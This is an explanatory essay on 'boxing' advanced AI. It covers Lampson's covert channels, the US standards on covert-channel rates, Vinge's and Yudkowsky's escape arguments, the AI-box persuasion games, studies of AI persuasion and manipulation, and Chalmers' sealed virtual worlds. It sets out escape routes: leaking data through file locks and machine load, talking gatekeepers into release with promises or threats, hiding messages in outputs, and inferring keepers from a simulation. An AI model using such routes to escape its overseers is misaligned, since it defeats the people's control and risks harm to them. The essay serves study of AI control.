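# Boxing advanced AI: the confinement proposals of 2010 to 2016 and why researchers stopped relying on them

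## What confining an AI means and where the idea came from

Confining an artificial intelligence, informally called "boxing" it, means keeping it from affecting the outside world or passing information to it except through authorised channels. The idea comes up mostly in debates about superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could do enormous damage if its goals clashed with human ones, and nobody knows how to guarantee that they would not. If engineers could seal the system off, they might be able to study it or ask it questions before anyone had solved that harder problem. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on such proposals most intensively between about 2010 and 2016, but much of what they used was older, including the technical vocabulary, which dates from 1973, and one of the main objections, which dates from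 1993.

### The basic terms

Confinement can be physical or informational. Physical confinement restricts the machine's means of acting. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared this to literal boxing, in which engineers put the AI in a container and let it act on the world only through a specific set of actuators, the devices by which a computer produces effects outside itself. Other physical measures include an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection, and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Informational confinement restricts what the machine learns and what it can tell its keepers. They might withhold everything about the building and its staff, or accept only a yes or a no in reply to each question. Physical isolation doesn't limit information by itself, since a computer in a locked vault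 could still chat all day with a technician.

Boxing is a form of capability control, which means limiting what an AI is able to do. Danaher contrasted this with the other main approach in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of his commentary on a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. That approach is usually called motivation selection, the term used on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It means shaping what an AI wants so that it does no harm even when free. "Alignment" is a later and broader term for such work. Capability control appeals to people who doubt they can get the motives right, because a perfect box would hold any system whatever its goals. But every restriction also makes the system less useful.

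How much usefulness a system loses when confined depends on its job. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a system that only answers questions an oracle. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own under an open-ended mandate. Confinement suits an oracle best, since only text has to leave the box. A genie ordered to build a bridge needs some way of moving steel, and a sovereign could not do its job from inside a box.

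An AI could try to leave its box without feeling resentment or longing for freedom. Suppose a system picks its actions by how well they serve some goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible. It would prove more theorems with more computers, and none if its keepers switched it off. More hardware and protection from the off switch both lie outside the box, and they would help with almost any other goal as well. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argued that an AI might endanger people without bearing them ill will, by putting the scarce resources they need to survive to other uses. The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead in pursuit of a goal and has some model of its own situation. A program without those abilities may do harm by accident, but its keepers have little reason to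 expect it to try to escape.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and a user might want to run a program that somebody else had written and kept secret. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called the user's program the customer and the borrowed program the service. The customer gives the service private data and gets back a result. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading data that the customer had not opened to it. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the data it had properly received to the service's owner. He pointed out that a service that computes wrongly at least leaves evidence in its output, whereas one that leaks generally leaves none.

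Some of the leaks on his list are obvious. The service could store the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could also hide information in its bill, which the owner has to see. A customer who insisted on a standard form of bill could cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

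Lampson credited the two subtlest leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. The first uses file locks, which in many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The service opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0, and an accomplice outside learns the bit by checking whether it can open the same file. The programs use two more files to signal that a bit is ready and that it has been received, so they can pass a stream of any length. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write. The second leak uses the load on the machine. The service alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and an accomplice running at the same time detects the machine speeding up and slowing down. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

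Lampson drew three categories from these examples. Storage channels, such as the file lock, are places where the service can write and an outsider can read. The supervisor, the core program that manages the machine, maintains them. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on the machine's load.

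Lampson's first rule for closing these channels is that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. If it also called no other program, it would be confined, but Lampson thought this total isolation quite impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor. He therefore relaxed it to a rule he named transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The supervisor must be trusted and must guard every path. For storage, this takes careful but fairly ordinary programming. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which lets the customer determine everything the service feeds into them. The customer calculates the bill beforehand from published rates, much as a firm does with a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job. A last rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor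 to hold the program to the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or generating fake disk activity.

Lampson called this conceptually straightforward, which is true for channels that somebody has already found. But he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his list of examples covered only the range he had been able to think of.

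The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later applied this vocabulary to AI, though it fits imperfectly. Lampson's service has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the signal. A boxed AI may have no accomplice, which makes channels like the fluctuating load less useful to it. Lampson also treated the caller as safe. His rules stop information from reaching anyone else, but they don't limit what the service tells the caller. With a superintelligence, the caller is the person most at risk, because a clever answer might mislead or persuade them. Masking cannot prevent this, since keepers who could specify the answer in advance would have no reason to ask the question.

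### Why the security standards set a speed limit

Lampson had mentioned a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to leave the covert channels open and limit how much information they could carry. US government standards eventually took this approach. Part of the reason was already clear in Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's paper. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing signals, the machine would have to show each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the machine.

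Millen (1987) observed that covert channels remain even under an access policy that seems airtight, because a computer holds sources of information besides the files it protects. One such source is the error message that denies access to a file.

The US Department of Defense put its compromise into the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the rules by which it graded computers for handling classified material. The National Computer Security Center, which gives the history in *The Rainbow Books*, dates the first version to August 1983 and the Department's adoption of it as a standard to December 1985. In the chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* the Department defined a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the security policy. That is wider than Lampson's usage, since it takes in storage as well as timing. The Department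 then set thresholds:

| Rate of the channel | The Department's position |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; a system with such a channel hardly deserves to be called secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should, wherever possible, be able to audit its use |

The upper figure came from the speed at which many computer terminals of the time ran. The lower one was a concession, because some slow channels were "deeply ingrained in the system design" and reducing their capacity further would degrade the machine for its legitimate users. For its highest grades, the Department still required developers to search thoroughly for covert channels, measure or estimate the maximum rate of each, and justify any that remained.

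A covert channel that leaks one bit per second leaks 86,400 bits a day, or several pages of plain text. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. For similar reasons, Proctor and Neumann argued in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that many applications should not tolerate even slow covert channels.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed in *Covert Channels* that the rate can also be the wrong thing to measure. They began with the hypothesis that designers can never wholly eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems. In their example, the low-security part of a payroll program asks a secret part to calculate someone's pay and waits for an acknowledgement before resetting the hours worked. The secret part can signal to the low-security part by delaying the acknowledgement. Designers cannot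 block the acknowledgement without making the program unreliable, because the low-security part would never learn whether its message had arrived and might erase the hours before anyone had used them.

They then turned to capacity, which in information theory is the most bits per unit of time that a channel can carry in the long run. Imagine a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the next takes two, the next four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) falls to zero as n grows. Although its zero capacity suggests that it is safe, this channel delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that passes 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang wanted designers to apply a "small message criterion" as well, which covers how long a message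 can get through, how accurately and how fast. This may matter more for an AI box than it did for payrolls, because the keepers might fear a single short instruction that somebody acts on, and limiting the average rate would not prevent that.

### Good's proviso and Vinge's objection

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). A decade later, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was calling such machines "oracles". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one,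 the two might communicate by satellite and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Good did not see this as an escape, and suggested it, half in jest, as a possible route to world government.

Good's better-known statement came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often drop the proviso, as Gizmodo has noted, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good tied human survival to the early construction of such a machine. The proviso is an odd safeguard because people would have to trust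 the machine's advice on how to control it. That advice would be useless or harmful unless the machine was docile, in which case the problem of control would already be mostly solved.

Confinement looks like a way around that circle because people could lock the machine up first and then examine what it offers. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed this kind of plan. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a NASA symposium paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, described it as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". If you were shut up in your house with only limited data access to the outside, Vinge argued, and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that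 would incidentally set you free.

If a confined AI thinks a million times faster than its keepers, one minute for them is about 694 days for the AI, and an eight-hour shift is more than 900 years. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the AI. He gave no derivation for the million-to-one ratio. Good had written in 1962 that future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron, though faster components alone would not make a machine think faster.

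Vinge's analogy leaves two gaps. First, speed gives the prisoner time to think but no new facts. Each reply from the keepers takes years to arrive by the prisoner's clock, so it learns about them very slowly, and it learns little if they say little. Second, extra time alone may not be enough to find a way out. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs fast, from the strong kind, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of doggy living. The prisoner in the house is only the weak kind. Vinge took this as a reason to worry more, because the strong kind could be far more capable than his example.

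Vinge separately objected to the other half of Drexler's plan, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a less able machine, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. Competition also works against boxes, because a firm or government whose AI may only answer yes or no will be at a disadvantage against a rival that lets its AI act.

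### "That Alien Message"

In his short story *That Alien Message*, published online on 22 May 2008, Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explored how much a fast mind could work out if its keepers told it almost nothing. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140. One day stars across the sky begin to brighten or dim, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes spell out binary digits. They stop after 4,194,304 digits, about a month and a half, and the next batch comes ten years later.

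Scientists spend the decade on the first batch. They find that the digits fall into groups of 32, which form a grid 512 wide and 256 high, and that the grid is probably a picture, perhaps a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture fits small movements of those objects, but after the third they have to revise the physics. By the fifth, they see almost exactly what they predicted. Millennia later they recognise beings who are trying to teach them the word for "rock", and conclude that the senders are not very intelligent.

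To escape, the humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien internet, work out the alien equivalent of protein chemistry, and trick someone into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines. By then, three days have passed for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. In the story, the humans represent the AI and the aliens represent its keepers.

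Yudkowsky meant the story as a correction to people who reassure themselves that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agreed that the limit exists. A single extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit with no correlation to a fact reveals nothing about it. But twenty bits can narrow a million possibilities to one, and a single picture in the story holds more than four million bits, though many of them are redundant. He thought that even his imaginary physicists came nowhere near the limit. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

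No experiment supports this claim, and the limit is an upper bound that gives little indication of how close any real machine could come. One early reader asked for a proof of concept and was told that any AI able to pass such a test would be too dangerous to test. Another objected that the humans in the story bring senses, experience of a rich world and centuries of physics to the task, and that a mind that had only ever seen the grids might make nothing of them. That is a fair objection to the falling apple example, but it helps the keepers of a real AI only if they have also kept the system ignorant. An AI taught human physics and psychology would start from about where the story's humans do.

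## The AI-box experiments: can a human guard refuse to release an AI?

The humans in Yudkowsky's story get out partly by persuading the aliens to help them. Six years earlier, he had tried to show that persuasion alone could get an AI out of its box. People kept telling him that they could always refuse to release an AI, whatever it typed. He answered that a mind both faster and better than theirs would make them want to release it. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, he reported that he had begun testing this claim on volunteers, playing the AI himself.

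### The rules and the first five games

The game takes place by text in a private chat. One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, who has the power to let it out but may resolve beforehand never to do so. The two talk for at least two hours, and if the AI is still in the box at the end, the gatekeeper collects the stake, which was $10 in the first game. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's report, the AI player may threaten the gatekeeper within the fiction but may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. These rules exclude every technical means of escape, including the covert channels that worried Lampson, and test only whether the gatekeeper keeps refusing.

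Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Yudkowsky described both in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but thought this proved nothing. He said he couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind, and he bet Yudkowsky $20 on the outcome.

Both players also promise to reveal nothing except the result unless both agree. When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that the secrecy was part of the point. He argued that readers of a transcript would decide that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that", whereas people who did not know what had happened would find it harder to convince themselves they were safe.

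Some people later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Including his two earlier wins, he won three of five games. He has disclosed only that he used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

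Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. Five games are too few to show whether gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose. If the stakes made no difference and his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers also differed in another way, according to Yudkowsky, who thought the later ones were merely curious and did not sincerely believe that no AI could persuade them.

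### Games played by others

Justin Corwin ran the largest series, with 26 games. As described in the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, he approached his subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. According to the page, both men won many games but not all. It gives no exact tally for Corwin.

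A player known as Tuxedage had a more mixed record. Tuxedage lost an attempt in January 2013, then reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic and one as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage then lost twice more as the AI. In one of those games, Tuxedage and a gatekeeper called Alexei exchanged about 13,000 words over two and a half hours, at stakes of $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. Alexei had worried beforehand that the AI player might announce a mathematical algorithm that compelled him to open the box, and that the rules would oblige him to obey. Tuxedage thought Yudkowsky's rules were too easy on the gatekeeper, who could type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook until the time ran out. Tuxedage's own version banned both.

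Some gatekeepers won and others lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper shared a home with the AI player and had no money at stake. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. For most games, the only public record is a player's statement of who won. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) also describes the play, and the AI Alignment Forum lists a log of a game between MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

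### From a persuaded gatekeeper to a superintelligence

People who cite the games usually argue that a superintelligence could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. They reason that a person pretending to be an AI has done this using only text, even with people who had resolved not to give in, and that a superintelligence would be more persuasive. The philosopher David Chalmers drew on the games in his discussion of sealed systems. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper about AGI, a system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, cited both Yudkowsky's wins and the replications. It concluded that past some level of intelligence an untrusted AGI should not hold two-way conversations at all. An astronomy paper, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), imagined people running an AI received from aliens on a computer on the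 Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. It held that current research shows even well-designed boxes are useless, because the AI would persuade or trick its keepers.

Yudkowsky's opponents had said there was no chance they would give in, and one honest loss is enough to refute that claim. The games don't show that every gatekeeper would give in, and several did not. A real box, however, would have to hold every time. If a gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving in during each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the games can't be used to estimate it because the players choose whether to play and whether to report the result.

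The secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. Ron Garret, commenting on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, thought it overwhelmingly more probable that the AI player had paid the gatekeeper to announce a release, and remarked that secret protocols are anathema to science. Yudkowsky has denied bribing anyone, and fraud would not easily explain wins by several unconnected players, including at least one win reported by the losing gatekeeper. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't judge whether an argument that worked in the game would also work on a real guard. Publication has a drawback too. The top comment under pinkgothic's account came from a reader who recalled Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy and then wrote that he would never have done what that gatekeeper did. He may have been right, or he may have been overestimating his own resistance, as Yudkowsky predicted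 readers would. Instead of publishing the logs, the players could have let a trusted third party read them and judge how hard the gatekeeper had tried.

It is also unclear how much the gatekeepers cared about keeping the AI in the box. In the original thread, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2002) asked why they had wanted to do so. He suggested that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the commitment was. This would have taken little effort, and it would have helped with the concern that some volunteers had a reason to lose. Most of them came from circles that already took superintelligence seriously, and a player who believes that relying on boxes is dangerous has some reason to lose, since a loss publicizes the danger.

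Yudkowsky distinguished the experiment from role-playing. He wrote in the same thread that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas the experiment could legitimately have shown that the AI had none. But the gatekeeper is still pretending. No disaster follows a release, and someone who is tired or impressed can give in and lose only a small bet. Real guards would have much more to fear. They would also have more to gain, because a real AI might offer them wealth or a cure for a disease, or correctly predict a catastrophe and then claim that it could have prevented it. And they would have to hold out for months or years against an opponent cleverer than anyone who has played the AI. Some of these differences make release more likely and others make it less likely, and nobody has measured the net effect.

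### Measured evidence on AI persuasion

Since then, researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people under controlled conditions. The largest test of AI against skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

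The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted opinion by about 14 points more than the control conversation in the first two experiments. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
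| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

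The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all groups this number correlated closely with how far people moved. The accuracy of the claims mattered little. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

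This last result may be the most worrying for a gatekeeper, who has to judge whether an AI's reasons for release are true. The rest of the evidence applies less well to gatekeepers. The participants had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. Moving an average opinion by 14 points on a 100-point scale is also much easier than getting one person to do something they have promised never to do. The gift experiment comes closer because it measured an action, but the most anyone could give away was £1. The persuaders received the coaching, so the results don't show whether training would make a listener harder to persuade. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the first three experiments.

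*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about guards who have been warned. In the study, 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI that, in half of the tasks, secretly tried to make them choose badly. It succeeded 65.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 30.4% when a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the person of manipulation as it happened. Even a weaker model could give useful warnings. In one task, which resembles a gatekeeper's choice, an AI coding assistant tried to get read and write access to the user's home folder, and the warnings cut its success by 39 percentage points. The warnings also made people somewhat warier of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. The study tested ordinary users in short tasks with little at stake, and a trained guard who expected manipulation from the start might do much better.

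Expertise and an official role don't guarantee resistance to persuasion either. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that he came to believe the model was sentient and went public with the claim. Nobody had given LaMDA the goal of persuading him. This is a single case, and Lemoine wasn't deciding whether to release an AI, but his job resembled the gatekeeper's in boxing proposals.

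### Taking the decision away from one guard

The game makes one person decide on the spot, whereas real keepers could take time and consult others. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* wrote that he would often tell a real boxed AI that its argument sounded plausible and that he would think about it overnight and ask some other clever people. A delay gives people time to check the AI's claims and removes the advantage of making many claims quickly. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured took months, so it offers less support for an overnight pause than it might seem to.

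Keepers could also require several guards to agree before releasing the AI. If each of three guards had a 10% chance of giving in, and their failures were independent, all three would give in one time in a thousand. But the same AI would be talking to all of them, and an argument that works on one may well work on the others. If their failures coincided completely, the chance would still be 10%. Keeping the guards apart and showing them different material would help, but it would also stop them from pointing out flaws in the AI's arguments to one another.

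A stricter arrangement gives the people who talk to the AI no means of releasing it. The AI would then have to persuade one of them to win over the people who can, which is harder than persuading a gatekeeper directly. However, it might not need to be released if the person it talks to follows its advice in the outside world, as Vinge's prisoner hoped his masters would.

Keepers could instead restrict the conversation. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that this weakens persuasion, but the AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, about as far as the coached debaters did. Much narrower answers, such as yes or no, would leave less room for argument. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended caution even with outputs that involve no conversation. An AI asked for pictures might hide messages in them or use them to attack the software that displays them. For a sufficiently intelligent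 system, the paper advised keepers to handle even log files and performance figures with great care.

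## David Chalmers on AI in sealed virtual worlds, 2009–2012

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, proposed that engineers create an AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside, telling it nothing about themselves. An AI can only manipulate a gatekeeper if it knows or guesses that there is one, and the simulation was meant to keep it from finding out. Chalmers presented the idea on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference in New York, and published a more cautious version the following year.

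In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defined three terms. AI is any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system could count as AI++ whether or not it was conscious.

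Chalmers argued, following Good, that AI would lead to AI+ and then to AI++, because each generation of machines could design a more intelligent one. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, though he said a disaster or a deliberate ban might stop the process. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

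### The 2009 talk

In the talk, Chalmers envisaged using the virtual world to produce advanced AI as well as to confine it. According to Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), he compared four routes to greater intelligence. He called direct programming "really hard" and machine learning "still hard", and he thought engineers could not extend brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software, to higher levels. He favoured simulated evolution, in which programs compete in an artificial environment and engineers select the most intelligent. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) likened this environment to the world of the film *The Matrix* with only artificial inhabitants. Once these inhabitants were as intelligent as people, they would start building more intelligent AI, so the whole progression to AI++ could take place inside the simulation.

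Chalmers proposed a "leakproof singularity" with four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. The second rule refers to the pill that lets people leave the simulation in *The Matrix*, and it means that nothing an inhabitant does may open a way out. The third rule, against external input, matters most for the later argument. According to Wood, the keepers had to be able to watch the inhabitants without revealing their own reactions, which a superintelligence could use to manipulate them.

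Chalmers also wanted the keepers to intervene in the virtual world. Popular Science reported that they would adjust it to favour pro-human traits and drive anti-human ones to extinction. The New Atlantis, whose writer covered the talk live, reported that they would terminate undesirable intelligences. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on external input. If the keepers repeatedly removed one kind of mind, a clever inhabitant could notice the pattern and infer that somebody was choosing, and perhaps what they wanted.

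By 2010 Chalmers had softened several of these points, changing "no external input" to "minimize input". He no longer expected a virtual world to contain AI++, and he doubted that keepers would be justified in switching off a simulation whose inhabitants they disliked. He also warned that systems evolved to maximise their own reproduction were not especially likely to defer to another species, which is a serious problem for the route he had favoured in the talk. His article lists seven maxims, and virtual worlds come fifth, after starting with AI based on human brains if possible, giving other AIs human-friendly values, making the first AIs averse to creating successors, and going slow.

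Some of this may be a change of emphasis, because the talk is recorded mainly in listeners' summaries. A reader commenting under Wood's post two days later already took Chalmers to mean that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be pointless.

### Why a useful system has to leak

Chalmers distinguished internal constraints, which concern an AI's abilities and values, from external constraints, which concern its relations with people. A virtual world is an external constraint. He offered it as a way to check an AI's values, not as a substitute for good ones, since even engineers who had tried to build a benign AI would want to verify the result before giving it free access to the world. An AI in a simulated world could not directly compete with people for space and energy or hurt them, as one in a robot body could.

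Ideally, the laws of the simulated world would ensure that no action inside it could let anything out. Chalmers argued that this ideal fails if people want anything from the simulation. An AI with no effect on people would be of no use or interest to them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. He concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless".

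This argument shows only that some information must leave the box. US security standards of the 1980s already allowed some leakage, setting limits on how fast covert channels could transmit data. The system stays in the box until someone lets it out, and an observer who reads one number at the end of a run learns very little. To conclude that the system would escape, Chalmers needed a further premise about the people outside.

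Chalmers argued that whoever builds the virtual world will presumably be able to connect its inhabitants to the internet or give them physical bodies, because many of the benefits of AI+ depend on such access. The keepers therefore control the exit, and an AI that wants to leave has to influence them. If it knows about them and can talk to them, it can promise to cure diseases or end poverty, and it can point out how many people will die in the coming days and months if they keep it waiting. An AI++ could also work out from human psychology which messages would succeed. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games and had no doubt that an AI++ that could communicate with people and wanted to leave would do so.

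Chalmers was more confident than the games justify, since some gatekeepers never gave in. The comparison with mice doesn't settle the matter either, because people are far cleverer than mice and can trap or train them, but cannot talk them into anything. The outcome depends on how well a superintelligence could predict human decisions by studying them closely, which nobody knows. Still, a gatekeeper would be unwise to count on resisting the AI.

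Forbidding conversation does not solve the problem if the AI already knows about people. Chalmers argued that an AI++ with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology, and could then behave in ways that made its observers release it. He gave no example, but the AI might behave so kindly, or suffer so visibly, that someone watching decided to free it. The keepers therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so they can neither talk to the AI nor let it learn facts about humans. Developers of today's language models break this rule from the start by training them on enormous amounts of human text.

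Even an AI that has read nothing can get some evidence about its designers from the virtual world they built. Chalmers advised designers to minimize quirks in that world and any hint that it was designed. He joked in a footnote about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for flaws that revealed their designers' weaknesses. An AI++, or superintelligence, might find clues that the designers had overlooked. Without any clues, it might still devise exit strategies based only on the possibility that its world had designers. Chalmers therefore concluded that if a superintelligence in a virtual world "wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

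This last step is the weakest. An AI that knows only the physics of its own world has to guess what kind of beings might be watching, and behaviour that would move one kind might alarm another. If the keepers never respond, it cannot learn from a failed attempt. The humans in "That Alien Message" had an easier task because the aliens were trying to communicate with them. Chalmers's "almost certainly" is more plausible for a system that talks to people or has read their books than for one that knows nothing about them. But an AI that knows nothing about people can't answer their questions, so they could learn from it only by watching it.

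### Why Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds

Chalmers reserved the proposal for the early stages, when the systems are only AI or AI+. He thought it reasonable to expect that if the keepers allowed no red pills and avoided communication, they would have at least an initial period in which they could observe the systems without giving them control over the human world. He did not call this foolproof, but thought it almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies, and concluded that "we should certainly design AI in virtual worlds". The period of safety depends heavily on the rule against communication, because even plain AI is by his definitions as intelligent as an average person, and ordinary people playing the AI have talked gatekeepers into releasing them.

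An AI in a virtual world can run no faster than the underlying computer allows, and simulating something like an entire physical world, or the fine physical detail of a brain, would take enormous computing power. Chalmers suggested a design that needs less computing power, similar to existing virtual worlds, in which one process simulates a simple physics and another runs the inhabitants' minds.

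Under this design, inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains. Chalmers expected them to endorse something like Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world, and they would be right about the world they could see. They would also struggle to improve themselves, because they could not access the processes that produce their thoughts. They might build computers inside the simulation and develop AI on those, but this would bring back the heavy computing load. Otherwise the keepers would have to give them special access to their own minds.

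All this limits how far intelligence could grow inside the box. Chalmers thought this "may not be a bad thing", because researchers could study the early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

If researchers found that a system had undesirable properties, they could leave it in isolation. They could also slow down its simulation while they worked on systems in other virtual worlds. Vinge's prisoner got his advantage from thinking a million times faster than his keepers, but in a simulation the keepers control the speed. If they ran the AI at a thousandth of human speed, a year for them would be less than nine hours for it. Chalmers later remarked that inhabitants might be unable to detect a uniform speed-up of their world, and the same should be true of a uniform slowdown.

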